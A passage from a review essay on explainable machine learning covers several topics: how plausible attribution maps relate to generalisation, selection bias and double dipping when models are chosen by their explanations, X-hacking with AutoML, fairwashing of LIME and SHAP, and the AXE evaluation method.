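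These gains don't show that plausible maps lead to generalisation, because ALIGN's losses don't measure whether a map highlights what a person would consider relevant. If the classifier has already learned to recognise wolves by the snow, the mask that best satisfies the loss may cover the snow, and training would then reinforce the shortcut. The quality of the masks also mattered. Hong and colleagues tried replacing the learned masks with masks from SAM, a general-purpose program for outlining objects. On all four collections, accuracy on test pictures from the same collection was then lower than with no guidance, although their text describes the SAM masks as an improvement.

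Their theoretical argument contains an error as well. They offer a bound that, if the labels are equally spread in both places, limits the change in mean squared error to four times the change in the model's average output:

$$\big| \text{MSE}_{\text{new}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{old}} \big| \le 4 \, \big| E_{\text{new}}[f(x)] - E_{\text{old}}[f(x)] \big|.$$

This bound can fail when a shortcut reverses. Suppose the label is 1 or −1 equally often, and the background equals the label in the old data and its opposite in the new data. A model that outputs the background has an average output of 0 in both, so the bound implies that its error can't change, but the error rises from 0 to 4. The argument at the start of this section, about a model that ignores the background, doesn't depend on the bound.

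### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in which networks they compared and in what they counted as new data.

| Comparison | What varied between networks | Test data | Link with plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jia and colleagues | Design | Same source as training | Positive, but on birds mostly due to one network |
| Bang and colleagues, ImageNet | Design, size and training | Different pictures and classes | None found |
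| Viviano and colleagues, crosses | Training penalty | Separate shortcut, reversed | Positive |
| Viviano and colleagues, X-rays | Training penalty | Site or view, reversed | No reliable link |

A link between plausibility and performance is easier to find when performance varies widely, as it did among the bird classifiers because of AlexNet. That can't be the whole explanation, because average AUC in the view task ranged from 0.20 to 0.68 and plausibility still wasn't related to it. The location of the shortcut seems to matter more. The box beside the crosses and the coloured square beside the digits were both separate from the evidence the network should have used, so a map could show whether the network was using the shortcut instead. Site and view affect much of an X-ray, including the parts a doctor would examine, so a map may not reveal that the network is relying on them.

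A network's design can affect both its accuracy and how its maps look. This can create a correlation between the two even if sensible evidence plays no role, or hide a real one. Among the bird classifiers, VGG-11 was 71.7% accurate, but its Guided Grad-CAM maps scored 0.526, barely better than random. SqueezeNet was only 61.4% accurate, but its maps scored 0.678. Bang and colleagues found that gradient maps of transformers, which process a picture in square patches, often highlight rectangles and so score lower than those of convolutional networks. They advise against comparing scores between the two designs. Viviano and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single design, but had to remove one of its early layers because it made the maps too noisy to use.

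The results also depend on the attribution method. In the ImageNet comparison, IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM. Jia and colleagues found their highest correlations with Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the random-weight check. Differences between two networks' scores under that method may therefore reflect the networks' design more than what they learned.

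## How choosing by explanation biases the conclusion

A developer with several equally accurate models may keep the one with the most sensible map and then cite that map as a reason to trust the model. The map is weaker evidence than it seems, because the developer would have dropped any model with a strange-looking map. How much weaker depends on how many models there were to choose from, how noisy the map scores are and which faults a map can reveal.

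### Twenty chances to find the wanted explanation

As an illustration, suppose an analyst believes that income is the main predictor of whether people repay loans. Even if the belief is false, each model has a 10% chance of ranking income first. If the analyst trains 20 independent models, the probability that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88.$$

Suppose also that if the belief is true, each model has a 60% chance of ranking income first. If the analyst picks one model in advance and it ranks income first, that result is six times as likely when the belief is true as when it is false. A reader who gave the belief a 50% chance should raise that to 86%. But if the analyst searches all 20 models and shows one that ranks income first, the result is nearly certain when the belief is true and 88% likely when it is false. The same reader should then raise the probability only to 53%.

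Most of the evidence is in the 19 results the analyst leaves out. If 12 of the 20 models rank income first, that strongly supports the belief, and if only two do, that counts heavily against it. The analyst could publish the same model in either case.

Real models aren't independent, since they learn from the same data. If the 20 models fall into five groups whose members always share an explanation, the analyst has only five chances, and the probability drops to $1 - 0.9^5 = 0.41$. If all 20 always agree, it is 0.10. Correlation therefore makes a search less likely to succeed, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence, because 20 models that agree due to the same accident in the data provide no more evidence than one model.

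The error is worse when readers share the analyst's belief. Suppose a reader is already 80% sure of it. If they treat the chosen model as if the analyst had picked it in advance, they would become 96% sure, when the search justifies only 82%. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a related problem in brain network research, where some analyses accidentally present existing knowledge as a new discovery. Rubinov estimates that this affected more than three thousand studies in a decade.

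### Forking paths with a single model

The conclusion can be biased even if the analyst trained only one model. Gelman and Loken (2013) explain why in *The garden of forking paths*. They write a statistical test as $T(y; \phi)$, where $y$ is the data and $\phi$ stands for choices such as which cases to exclude and which groups to compare. A researcher who runs many tests and reports the best one is fishing. Gelman and Loken think it is more common for a researcher to run one test, but to have made other choices if the data had been different, so the test is really $T(y; \phi(y))$. The p-value is calculated as if the procedure were fixed, so it is wrong here even though the researcher ran only one test.

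One of their examples is a study that reported that the link between men's arm circumference and their views on redistributing wealth depended on social class. In the American data, this result became significant only after the researchers removed two survey questions that had proved unreliable there. Removing them may have been sensible, but the data prompted the decision. Gelman (2016) adds in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that readers therefore need more than a count of the analyses the researchers ran.

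The same thing can happen with one model and one heatmap. Suppose a doctor would accept any of five regions of an X-ray as a sensible place for a network to look, and a meaningless map has a 10% chance of landing on each. The map then has a 50% chance of looking medically plausible. The chance is higher if the analyst would have tried another attribution method or baseline after a disappointing result.

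Some interpretations can fit almost any map. In their survey of reinforcement learning, Atrey and colleagues found a paper in which the map highlighted a diver in a video game. The paper suggested that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy. If an analyst can assume such a mistake, the map is consistent with the agent either rescuing the diver or shooting at it.

Researchers can have this bias even when they know about it. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) reports that its own researchers, while previewing maps for a study, thought a map was good when it highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves.

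### Why the best-looking model disappoints

A developer may also choose by a number, such as how well each model's maps match an expert's outlines. Suppose the scores of 20 models follow a normal distribution. On average, the highest is then 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Let quality be a model's accuracy at another hospital, also measured in standard deviations from the mean. If score and quality have a correlation of 0.45 and a linear relationship, the chosen model's expected quality is

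$$0.45 \times 1.87 = 0.84.$$

Choosing by maps helped in this illustration, since a model picked at random would have an expected quality of 0. The mistake is to expect the model to be as exceptional as its maps. With 100 models to choose from, the best score rises to 2.51 and the expected quality to 1.13. The choice is better, but the gap between appearance and quality grows from 1.03 to 1.38. (A correlation of 0.45 may also be generous, given that the chest X-ray experiments found no reliable link.)

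The gap has two causes that need different remedies. Scoring the maps on only a few images adds noise, and the scores would track quality imperfectly even with unlimited images. Suppose the developer's scores from a few images have a correlation of 0.75 with the scores the models would get on unlimited images, and the unlimited-image scores have a correlation of 0.6 with quality. If the noise from using few images is unrelated to quality, the developer's scores have a correlation of 0.75 × 0.6 with quality, which is the original 0.45.

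If the developer scores the winner again on the same number of fresh images, its expected score is $0.75^2 \times 1.87 = 1.05$. This corrects the exaggerated map score but doesn't change the model, whose expected quality is still 0.84. Scoring all 20 models on a very large number of images before choosing would raise the winner's expected quality to $0.6 \times 1.87 = 1.12$. More images can't help beyond that, because the remaining gap comes entirely from the difference between having sensible maps and performing well. The developer needs labelled data from another hospital to measure performance there.

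Noise also makes the worst model look worse than it is. Its expected score is −1.87 on the first images and −1.05 on fresh ones, although the model hasn't changed. A developer who tries to repair only the worst-looking model would therefore see its maps improve by 0.82 standard deviations even if the repair did nothing. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives a similar example from neuroscience, in which researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment. The neurons with low initial activity then appear to respond to the treatment.

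### Double dipping in brain research

Neuroscientists call this kind of error circular analysis, or double dipping. It means using the same data to select something and then to measure it. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed how large the error can be, using brain scans of people who looked at pictures and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. A scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. The researchers first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently under different conditions. They split the data into training and test halves only afterwards, and then tried to work out from the test half which judgement people were making and what kind of object they saw.

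The analysis was more than 90% accurate on both questions, where guessing would give 50%. It did about as well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to 50%. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, so that finding was a product of double dipping. Accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, so double dipping had exaggerated that finding.

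The data was split too late, because the test half had already been used for selection. A developer makes the same mistake by comparing 20 models' maps on the test images, keeping the model with the best maps, and reporting its map score on those same images.

Careful statistics during selection don't remove the bias. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues made a brain region equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, correcting for multiple tests. Voxels at the region's edge were more likely to be included if noise had raised their activity under A. When the researchers then compared A with B, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 runs, compared with about five expected from a valid test.

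They also checked all 134 functional MRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the papers and couldn't tell for another 20. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, since some of the distortions may have been small or irrelevant to those claims. They point out that circularity is "the error that beautifies results", which gives researchers and journals a reason to tolerate it. They mainly recommend using independent data for selection and measurement. Researchers with little data can split it repeatedly, as long as they redo the selection within each split.

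### What a filter leaves behind

A developer may reject every model with a suspicious map instead of keeping only the best model. Suppose that 40 of 100 models are sound, 30 rely on a shortcut that is visible in a map, such as a tag, and 30 rely on one that isn't, such as overall brightness. The map check rejects 90% of the models with visible shortcuts and 10% of the others. The table gives the expected number of models left.

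| Checks so far | Sound | Visible shortcut | Invisible shortcut | Share sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% |
| Map check | 36 | 3 | 27 | 55% |
| Map check twice | 32.4 | 0.3 | 24.3 | 57% |
| Map check, then outside data | 32.4 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 78% |

The map check is worth doing, since it raises the share of sound models from 40% to 55%. But a model that passes is more likely to have an invisible shortcut than one picked at random from the original 100 (41% compared with 30%). Invisible shortcuts make up nine tenths of the remaining faults, up from half, so the developer would learn little from looking at the maps again.

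In the third row, adding a second map check with the same error rates gains only two percentage points, even assuming that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. In the last row, the second check is replaced by a test on data from another source, which rejects 70% of the models with either kind of shortcut and 10% of the sound ones. That test is less sensitive to visible shortcuts than the map check, but it helps far more because it can detect the faults that remain after the first check.

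The numbers change again if the developer trains the models to pass the map check. Suppose a penalty on suspicious maps removes all the visible shortcuts. If the 30 affected models become sound, 70 of the 100 models are sound, as are 63 of the 90 that pass the check. If the 30 switch to invisible shortcuts instead, only 36 of the 90 that pass are sound. Because 90 models pass in both cases, the developer can't tell from the pass rate which one happened.

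### A faithful explanation of an unrepresentative model

Kriegeskorte and colleagues distinguish double dipping, which distorts measurements, from another kind of selection bias, selectively reporting accurate results. The distinction matters for attribution maps because fresh data can correct a distorted measurement, but it can't make selectively reported results representative.

Suppose ten models predict loan repayment equally well. A faithful attribution method ranks job tenure as the most important feature in nine of them and income in the tenth. An analyst who finds the income explanation more plausible publishes the tenth model, and income still ranks first when the model is run on new customers. The published model does rely mainly on income, but that is weak evidence that income is the main predictor of repayment, since nine equally good models rely mainly on something else. Further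 tests of the published model can't reveal this problem, so the analyst has to explain the other nine models too and report how much the explanations differ.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a related distinction between estimation error and non-identifiability. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to be related to the photographs, because it did not correct for the number of tests. The paper classes this as estimation error, which ordinary statistical practice can address. It considers non-identifiability, in which several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, a deeper problem. A Rashomon set has the same problem at the level of models, because several models fit the data equally well.

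The paper also recommends checks like the random-weight check. A developer who selects networks by their maps could test the selection the same way, by training 20 networks on shuffled labels and keeping the one with the most plausible maps. If its maps look as good as those of the network the developer originally chose, the original network's maps are no evidence that it learned anything useful. But this check would not show whether the original network is typical of equally accurate models.

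Choosing a plausible model sometimes helps an analyst get closer to the truth about the world. If experiments have already shown that income affects repayment, the model that relies on income may be the best of the ten. But the evidence for that effect comes from the experiments, and the analyst can't count the model's explanation as further confirmation.

### Explanations read as facts about the data

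In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers to see how business researchers use SHAP and LIME. They judged that 42.5% of the papers treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data, for example about which smartphone features customers prefer. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

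To test whether such conclusions hold up, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets from known formulas, each with 5,000 cases. They trained many models on each dataset, kept the one that predicted best and compared its explanations with the formula in two ways. Direction alignment measures how often changing a feature moves its explanation in the same direction as the true outcome. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the importance of the features in the model and in the formula:

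$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_j (R_j - R^*_j)^2}{d(d^2 - 1)},$$

where $R_j$ is the rank of feature $j$ in the model, $R^*_j$ is its rank in the formula and $d$ is the number of features.

Alignment was high on average but poor on some datasets, with SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment each falling as low as about 0.5. For direction, that is no better than guessing. The strength test was fairly lenient, because Wang and colleagues found the true ranking by applying the same explanation method to the formula. Any feature that SHAP overrates in both the model and the formula would therefore count as correctly ranked.

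They next compared the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy. In one extreme case, from a dataset with 20 features, one model ranked a feature first and another ranked it eleventh. On average, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. But one extreme case is enough for an analyst to choose a model that gives their preferred explanation, provided it involves the right feature.

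Averaging the explanations of the ten models improved SHAP's direction alignment slightly, but the bad cases remained. Disagreement between the models was more useful as a warning sign. For SHAP, the models' agreement on the ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with how well the ranking matched the formula. For direction, the correlation was only 0.33.

The 0.79 may be too optimistic for real data. In the simulations, the models received the features that had produced the outcome, so their errors were unlikely to be the same. If every X-ray of a sick patient has a hospital's tag, all ten networks may rely on the tag and agree perfectly. Poiret and colleagues also found that agreement doesn't require good models. On a set of German credit records, where no model predicted well, the models' explanations were closer to the consensus with very few training examples than with somewhat more.

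Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing them with other methods. They cite Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find features that might affect whether a restaurant survives, then estimated the effects with causal forests, a method designed for that purpose. The warning about double dipping applies here too, because an analyst who finds and tests a hypothesis on the same records may only confirm a chance pattern in them.

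## Searches for models with a chosen explanation

An analyst who wants a particular explanation can search for a model that gives it using automated machine learning (AutoML) software, which tries many combinations of data preparation, model type and settings, and normally returns the most accurate result. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, tested how easily someone could use such software to find an accurate model with an explanation chosen in advance. They named the practice after p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A drug company might want a model in which its drug is unrelated to side effects, or an organisation might want one in which a protected characteristic plays no part in its decisions. Sharma and colleagues say they have no evidence of anyone doing this in practice.

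### Defensible models

The analyst needs a model that reviewers will accept. Sharma and colleagues call a choice defensible if the analyst can offer a plausible justification for it, either because the model predicts better than some baseline or because the choice is standard practice in the field. Software can check only the first of these easily, so in the experiments a defensible model is one that is at least as accurate as the baseline $m_0$. If $S$ is the set of models the software has trained, the defensible ones are

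$$R = \{ m \in S : \text{perf}(m) \ge \text{perf}(m_0) \}.$$

This is a Rashomon set with the baseline, instead of the best model, as its reference point. Suppose the analyst wants to claim that feature $j$, the most important one in the baseline, hardly matters. The models with a suitable explanation are

$$C = \{ m \in S : \text{rank}_m(j) > 3 \},$$

where rank 1 is the most important feature. The overlap $R \cap C$ is the confirmatory Rashomon set, and the analyst can publish any model in it.

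An analyst can find such a model in two ways. The first is to run ordinary AutoML software that searches for accuracy alone, then choose among the resulting models. This needs no special tools, and an inexperienced analyst might do it without thinking of it as manipulation. The second is a directed search that optimizes for both high accuracy and low importance of feature $j$. The software keeps each model for which no other model is better on one goal without being worse on the other, and the analyst chooses among these. An analyst could add further goals, such as a low risk of getting caught, but the experiments used only these two.

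### An hour of ordinary search

For the first experiment, Sharma and colleagues used 23 tabular datasets for binary classification. The baseline was a random forest with default settings. They ran the program auto-sklearn for one hour on each dataset, with a limit of 100 seconds per model. For every model it returned, they computed SHAP values on 100 test cases and ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value.

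In about a third of the datasets, the baseline's top feature stayed among the top three in every model that was more accurate than the baseline. In a similar share of datasets, it dropped out of the top three in almost all of the more accurate models.

An analyst would gain little by searching in that last group, although it looks the most vulnerable. If nearly every better model ranks the feature low, the baseline was the exception, and publishing one of the better models gives readers a fair impression. Cherry-picking misleads most in the remaining third, where only some accurate models rank the feature highly, or when the analyst wants to keep an explanation that most good models contradict.

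The standard for a defensible model was also low. The German credit dataset has 1,000 applicants, a fifth of them in the test set, so a model could count as more accurate by classifying one more person out of 200 correctly. With many models to try, some will do so by luck. The top-three cut-off is also much stricter for some datasets than for others. In the blood-donation data, which have four features, the target had to come last, while in the largest dataset, which has 1,776, it only had to fall to fourth place.

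### Height and heart disease

A feature's rank doesn't show whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction, and an analyst may care more about this direction. Sharma and colleagues measured direction by fitting a straight line to each feature's SHAP values. A positive slope means higher values of the feature go with a higher predicted risk.

In a heart disease dataset, height was one of the baseline model's more important features. The baseline and some other models gave height a positive slope or none, but several models more accurate than the baseline gave it a negative one. An analyst could publish one of these more accurate models with its plot as evidence that being tall protects the heart, without mentioning that other good models show the opposite.

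Each slope might accurately describe its model. Suppose the data also include weight. Among people of the same weight, the taller ones are leaner, so a model that uses both measurements may give height a negative slope. A model that uses height without weight may give it a positive slope, because taller people tend to weigh more. Neither slope measures the effect of height itself. Slopes close to zero could also change sign by chance, since each line is fitted to only 100 people.

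### How much faster a directed search is

Sharma and colleagues built their own software for the second experiment because no existing AutoML program could do everything the directed search required. They took the four most important features from each baseline, 92 in total, and tried to reduce each one's importance without losing accuracy. They compared Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next, with trying settings at random. Each search ran for 12 hours.

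They report that Bayesian optimisation was three times faster on average. For the features where Bayesian optimisation did better, it matched random search's best result three hours earlier on average. For the rest, random search matched the best Bayesian result about 55 minutes earlier. The threefold figure appears to be the ratio of those two leads, which does not measure relative speed. For example, if random search needed ten hours to reach its best result and Bayesian optimisation needed seven, Bayesian optimisation would have a three-hour lead but be only 1.4 times as fast.

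Neither search found a defensible model for 20 of the 92 features, and Sharma and colleagues count these features as robust to X-hacking. But a defensible model only has to match the accuracy of the baseline random forest, so finding none suggests that the searches never reached that accuracy. If so, they did not test whether the importance of these features could change.

The most worrying result is the speed of the directed search. Within an hour, it found a defensible model for 15 of the 23 datasets in which the feature originally ranked first was outside the top three. The median time among those 15 was 47 seconds, and the longest was 55 minutes, on the German credit records. Sharma and colleagues call this ten times faster than picking a model after an ordinary search, but they count the full hour they had set for that search, and an analyst could have looked at its results sooner. The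 directed search also had up to 292 processors, compared with 192 for the ordinary one, so an analyst with a laptop would wait much longer.

An ordinary search can give false reassurance. On the heart-disease data, the directed search took 24 seconds to make the top feature look unimportant. Sharma and colleagues had thought this might be difficult, because the models from the ordinary search gave the three leading features about the same importance as the baseline did.

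### Why redundant features make this easy

An analyst can move credit freely between two identical columns of a table, but doing so costs more accuracy the less alike the columns are. Suppose the outcome $y$ equals $x_1$, which has mean 0 and variance 1, and that $x_2 = x_1 + e$, where $e$ is independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Consider the models

$$f = (1 - w)\, x_1 + w\, x_2 = x_1 + w e.$$

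The mean squared error is $w^2 \sigma^2$. In a linear model, if SHAP fills in absent features independently of the others, the slope of a feature's SHAP values is its weight. With $w = 1$, $x_1$ gets no credit. With $w = 2$, $x_1$ has a weight of −1, so it appears to lower an outcome that it equals.

| Noise in $x_2$ | Error when $x_1$ gets no credit | Error when the sign of $x_1$ flips |
| --- | --- | --- |
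| $\sigma = 0.1$ | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Always predicting the average would give an error of 1. Flipping the sign barely increases the error when the features are nearly identical, but makes the model useless when the second feature is much noisier. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They could shift importance between two related features without losing accuracy, though they could shift less as the noise grew. They could also reverse a feature's SHAP values if its information was available elsewhere in the data, but not if the information was unique to that feature.

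They conclude that if all the features are independent, nobody can manipulate SHAP values without changing the model's accuracy. This is too strong if accuracy means the share of correct labels. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips. When they agree, the label is their shared value, and when they differ, another coin flip decides it. A model that copies $x_1$ and a model that copies $x_2$ are each right 75% of the time, which is the best any model can do, but their explanations are completely different. Both would score worse under a measure of error based on predicted probabilities than a model that uses both coins and predicts 50% when they disagree. Using such a measure for the baseline comparison would therefore leave the analyst with fewer models to choose from.

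### Comparing two AutoML programs

An analyst's freedom to choose among models depends on the AutoML program as well as on redundancy in the data. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared two popular programs, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 two-class datasets. Each program had two hours for each of four splits of the data. A model counted as near-best if its score was within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the program's best score, with tolerances from 1% to 25% of that best score.

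They define explanation hackability as

$$\text{XHack} = 1 - \max_j \frac{\text{number of near-best models with feature } j \text{ in their top } k}{\text{number of near-best models}}.$$

The fraction measures how widely the models agree that feature $j$ matters. The score is 1 minus the largest fraction for any feature. If the feature with the widest agreement is in the top $k$ of 40% of the near-best models, the score is 0.6.

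For most datasets, AutoGluon's score was close to zero at small tolerances, and its median rose slowly as the tolerance increased. H2O's scores were higher and varied more between datasets. Because the gap remained at every tolerance, Woźnica and colleagues attribute it to how the programs build models and conclude that H2O's users face a considerably higher risk of X-hacking. AutoGluon's best model also had a slightly higher AUC on average, 0.856 compared with H2O's 0.852.

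Two differences in the set-up, both present at every tolerance, could have contributed to the gap. Woźnica and colleagues capped H2O at 20 models because larger runs ran out of memory, while AutoGluon had no such cap. It is hard to tell which way this biased the score. In a small random sample of models, the most popular feature tends to look more popular than it is, which lowers the score. But AutoGluon may have trained many near-copies of the same model, which would make agreement look wider and lower its score too.

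Woźnica and colleagues also measured importance differently for the two programs. For AutoGluon, they always used permutation importance, which is the loss of performance after shuffling a feature's values. For H2O, they used the program's own estimates for most models, a separate permutation calculation for combined models, and the network's weights for neural networks. A feature's importance could therefore differ between two H2O models because of the method. This problem probably grew with the tolerance, since neural networks made up 12.4% of H2O's near-best models at 1% tolerance and 29.9% at 15%. Woźnica and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Limiting both programs to the same number of models and using one importance method throughout would show how much of the gap is real.

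### What a hackability score of zero means

Woźnica and colleagues interpret a score of zero to mean that nobody can manipulate the explanation without losing performance. The formula does not support this, because zero only requires the models to agree on one feature. Suppose ten models predict loan repayment, and we list the three most important features for each. Age and job tenure are in all ten lists, but the other feature is income in five models and existing debt in the other five. The score is zero, yet an analyst who wants to show that income matters can choose any of five models.

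An analyst can still find an unusual model when the score is low. If 99 of 100 models have age in their top three, the score is at most 0.01, but an analyst who wants to hide age needs only the one remaining model. The score is therefore a better measure of how much models typically disagree than of how easily someone could find one that disagrees. AutoGluon's near-best sets were larger, so its users may have more unusual models to choose from even with lower scores.

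The score can't reach 1. With $p$ features, each feature appears in the top $k$ of an average of $k/p$ of the models, so the most popular feature appears in at least that share, and the score can't exceed $1 - k/p$. With five features and $k = 3$, the maximum is 0.4. The 28 datasets have between 5 and 171 features, so a score of 0.4 could be the worst possible result for one dataset and a moderate one for another. This doesn't bias the comparison between the programs, because both used the same datasets.

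AutoGluon's average best AUC was 0.856, so a tolerance of 1% admits models with an AUC as low as 0.847, while a tolerance of 15% admits models as low as 0.727. Few reviewers would accept a model that much worse than the best one, so the scores at small tolerances are the most relevant to X-hacking.

### Altering a model to deceive an explainer

An analyst who X-hacks trains every model honestly and misleads readers only by leaving most of the models out. Fairwashing, making an unfair model look fair, can go further and produce a false explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) how to build a model that discriminates in its real decisions while its explanations look harmless. LIME and SHAP calculate each feature's importance from artificial inputs that often don't resemble real cases. The researchers' models behaved differently on those inputs, so the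 explanations described behaviour that real applicants or defendants would never encounter.

Slack and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, crime statistics for American communities, and the German credit records. Their original models decided purely by race or sex. With a single harmless feature as a decoy, LIME ranked the decoy first in every held-out case on the first two datasets and in 91% of cases on the third. SHAP was harder to deceive. With one decoy, the sensitive feature was no longer ranked first in 84 to 100% of cases. With two decoys, tested only on the first two datasets, the figures were 67 and 71%. The models altered to deceive SHAP also made some different decisions, agreeing with the original models on only 75 to 91% of held-out cases.

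Anders and colleagues (2020) also studied fairwashing, which Woźnica and colleagues describe as changing a model's internals while leaving its outputs the same. Fairwashing and X-hacking need different safeguards, because a better test of faithfulness could expose an altered model but not an X-hacked one. Building a model to deceive SHAP is also deliberate, whereas an analyst can X-hack by accident, by continuing to adjust the settings until the explanation makes sense.

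### Fixing the rule and reporting the range

The simplest protection against selective choice is to decide in advance how to choose the model. A team could commit to publishing the explanation of whichever model has the lowest loss on a named validation set after an hour of search. The plan must also specify the software, the search settings, the random seed, the explanation method and its baseline, because each can change the result. Sharma and colleagues suggest registering such plans, provided they cover all the models and settings that an AutoML program could try. A team that prefers models that agree with medical knowledge can write that preference into the plan.

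A fixed rule prevents the analyst from searching for an explanation, but the one model it selects may still be unlike most of the other good ones. For this reason, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) proposed studying a variable's importance across a whole class of well-performing models. For feature $j$ with importance $I_j(m)$ in model $m$, the analyst would report the range

$$\left[ \min_{m \in R} I_j(m), \; \max_{m \in R} I_j(m) \right].$$

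Dong and Rudin (2020) extended the idea to several features at once with variable importance clouds, which plot the importance of the features in every model of the Rashomon set. A cloud for models of loan repayment might show that income matters only in models that ignore job tenure. Separate importance ranges for the two features would not show this.

The example with two nearly identical features shows how such a range behaves. Among models of that form, the error stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model as long as the weight of $x_1$ lies between

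$$1 - \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sigma} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a tolerance of 0.01, the weight can be anything from 0 to 2. Raising the tolerance to 0.04 widens the range to between −1 and 3, so the weight can be positive or negative. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the same two tolerances give ranges of 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.6 to 1.4, so the analyst can safely report that the models give $x_1$ a positive weight. A reader who saw only one model from each case could not tell the cases apart.

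The range depends on the tolerance and on which kinds of model the analyst includes, so an analyst could still narrow it by choosing both after seeing the results. It is also hard to compute. AutoML programs train a limited number of models and keep mainly the accurate ones, so the observed range will usually be too narrow. An auditor could address this by running a directed search twice, once to make a feature look as unimportant as possible and once to make it look as important as possible, and reporting both results. In the heart-disease data, this would have shown within a minute that the top feature was easier to displace than it appeared in the ordinary search.

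### Disclosing the search and looking for traces

The analyst can also publish every model tried, with its accuracy and explanation. Readers could then count how many models support the published explanation. Publishing the models is practical because the software has already trained them. ARSA ML, the open-source package that Woźnica and colleagues wrote for their comparison, draws a chart of the most important features in each near-best model. However, the analyst decides what to disclose and can leave out a whole search that gave unwelcome results.

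Sharma and colleagues propose that, when an analyst discloses little, a reviewer with access to the data run a similar search and plot a histogram of the explanations. If the published value lies far out in the tail, the analyst may have searched for it. A model found by directed search could stand out clearly, because an ordinary search may produce nothing like it.

This check is least effective when X-hacking is easiest. If 30% of good models give height a negative slope, an analyst can pick one of them and the reviewer will see nothing unusual. An honest analyst may also look suspicious, because one in 20 models falls in the most extreme 5% by definition, and an expert's model may be unusual because it is better than what the software can produce. A reviewer could also compare the steps in the analyst's code with the published description and with common practice in the field. But Sharma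 and colleagues note that it is difficult to extract those steps correctly from code or text, and published analyses may not be examples of good practice.

### The AXE test and its perfect score

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, developed a method called AXE for judging whether an explanation is any good. It takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest and finds the $k$ real cases most similar to the one in question on those features alone. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to guess its output $m(x_i)$ for the original case. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the guess for case $i$, the score over $N$ cases is

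$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[ \hat{y}_i = m(x_i) \big],$$

the share of correct guesses. For one person whom a model had classified as diabetic, Rawal and colleagues compared four explanations using four features and five neighbours. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the gradient 0.4. With only five neighbours, each step in that ranking amounts to one person.

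AXE never runs the model on artificial inputs, so the deception that defeats LIME and SHAP can't affect it in the same way. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report that AXE detects fairwashing with a 100% success rate.

The figure comes from ten altered models on the three datasets that Slack and colleagues used. The researchers scored explanations they had written themselves, not the ones LIME and SHAP gave for these models. Each explanation named the sensitive feature, a decoy or some other feature as the only important one. AXE succeeded if explanations naming the sensitive feature scored higher on average than those naming a decoy.

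| Dataset | Altered models | Sensitive feature | Decoys | Other features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German credit | 2 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.62 |
| Criminal defendants | 4 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.73–0.76 | 0.53 |
| Crime in communities | 4 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.78–0.79 |

AXE passed all ten times. Two older measures, which change a feature's value and record how the output changes, failed three and seven times. Both depend on artificial inputs, so a model that produces misleading results from LIME or SHAP can also mislead these measures.

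The test was easy for AXE because the models' decisions on real cases depended almost entirely on one feature, so anyone who knew that feature could guess nearly every decision. If a lender's model used sex as one of 20 features, knowing the applicant's sex would improve the guesses only slightly. The experiment also included no fair models, so it doesn't show how often AXE raises false alarms.

An auditor with only one explanation would also need to know what score to expect. On the German credit data, explanations naming a decoy scored 0.68 or 0.69. About 69% of the applicants are men, and the models favoured men, so always guessing the more common decision would score about the same. An explanation scoring 0.69 might therefore be worthless there, although the same score could be fairly good on another dataset.

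AXE also gives high scores to features that only correlate with the decision. On the community data, features that the models did not use for real cases scored 0.78 to 0.79, higher than the decoys, presumably because they are related to the racial make-up of a community. If postcode predicted race perfectly and a model used only postcode, AXE would give a perfect score to an explanation that named race. That score would wrongly suggest that the model uses race, though an auditor might still want to know that the decisions follow racial lines.

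For the same reason, AXE can't distinguish between redundant features, which are the ones that make X-hacking easy.

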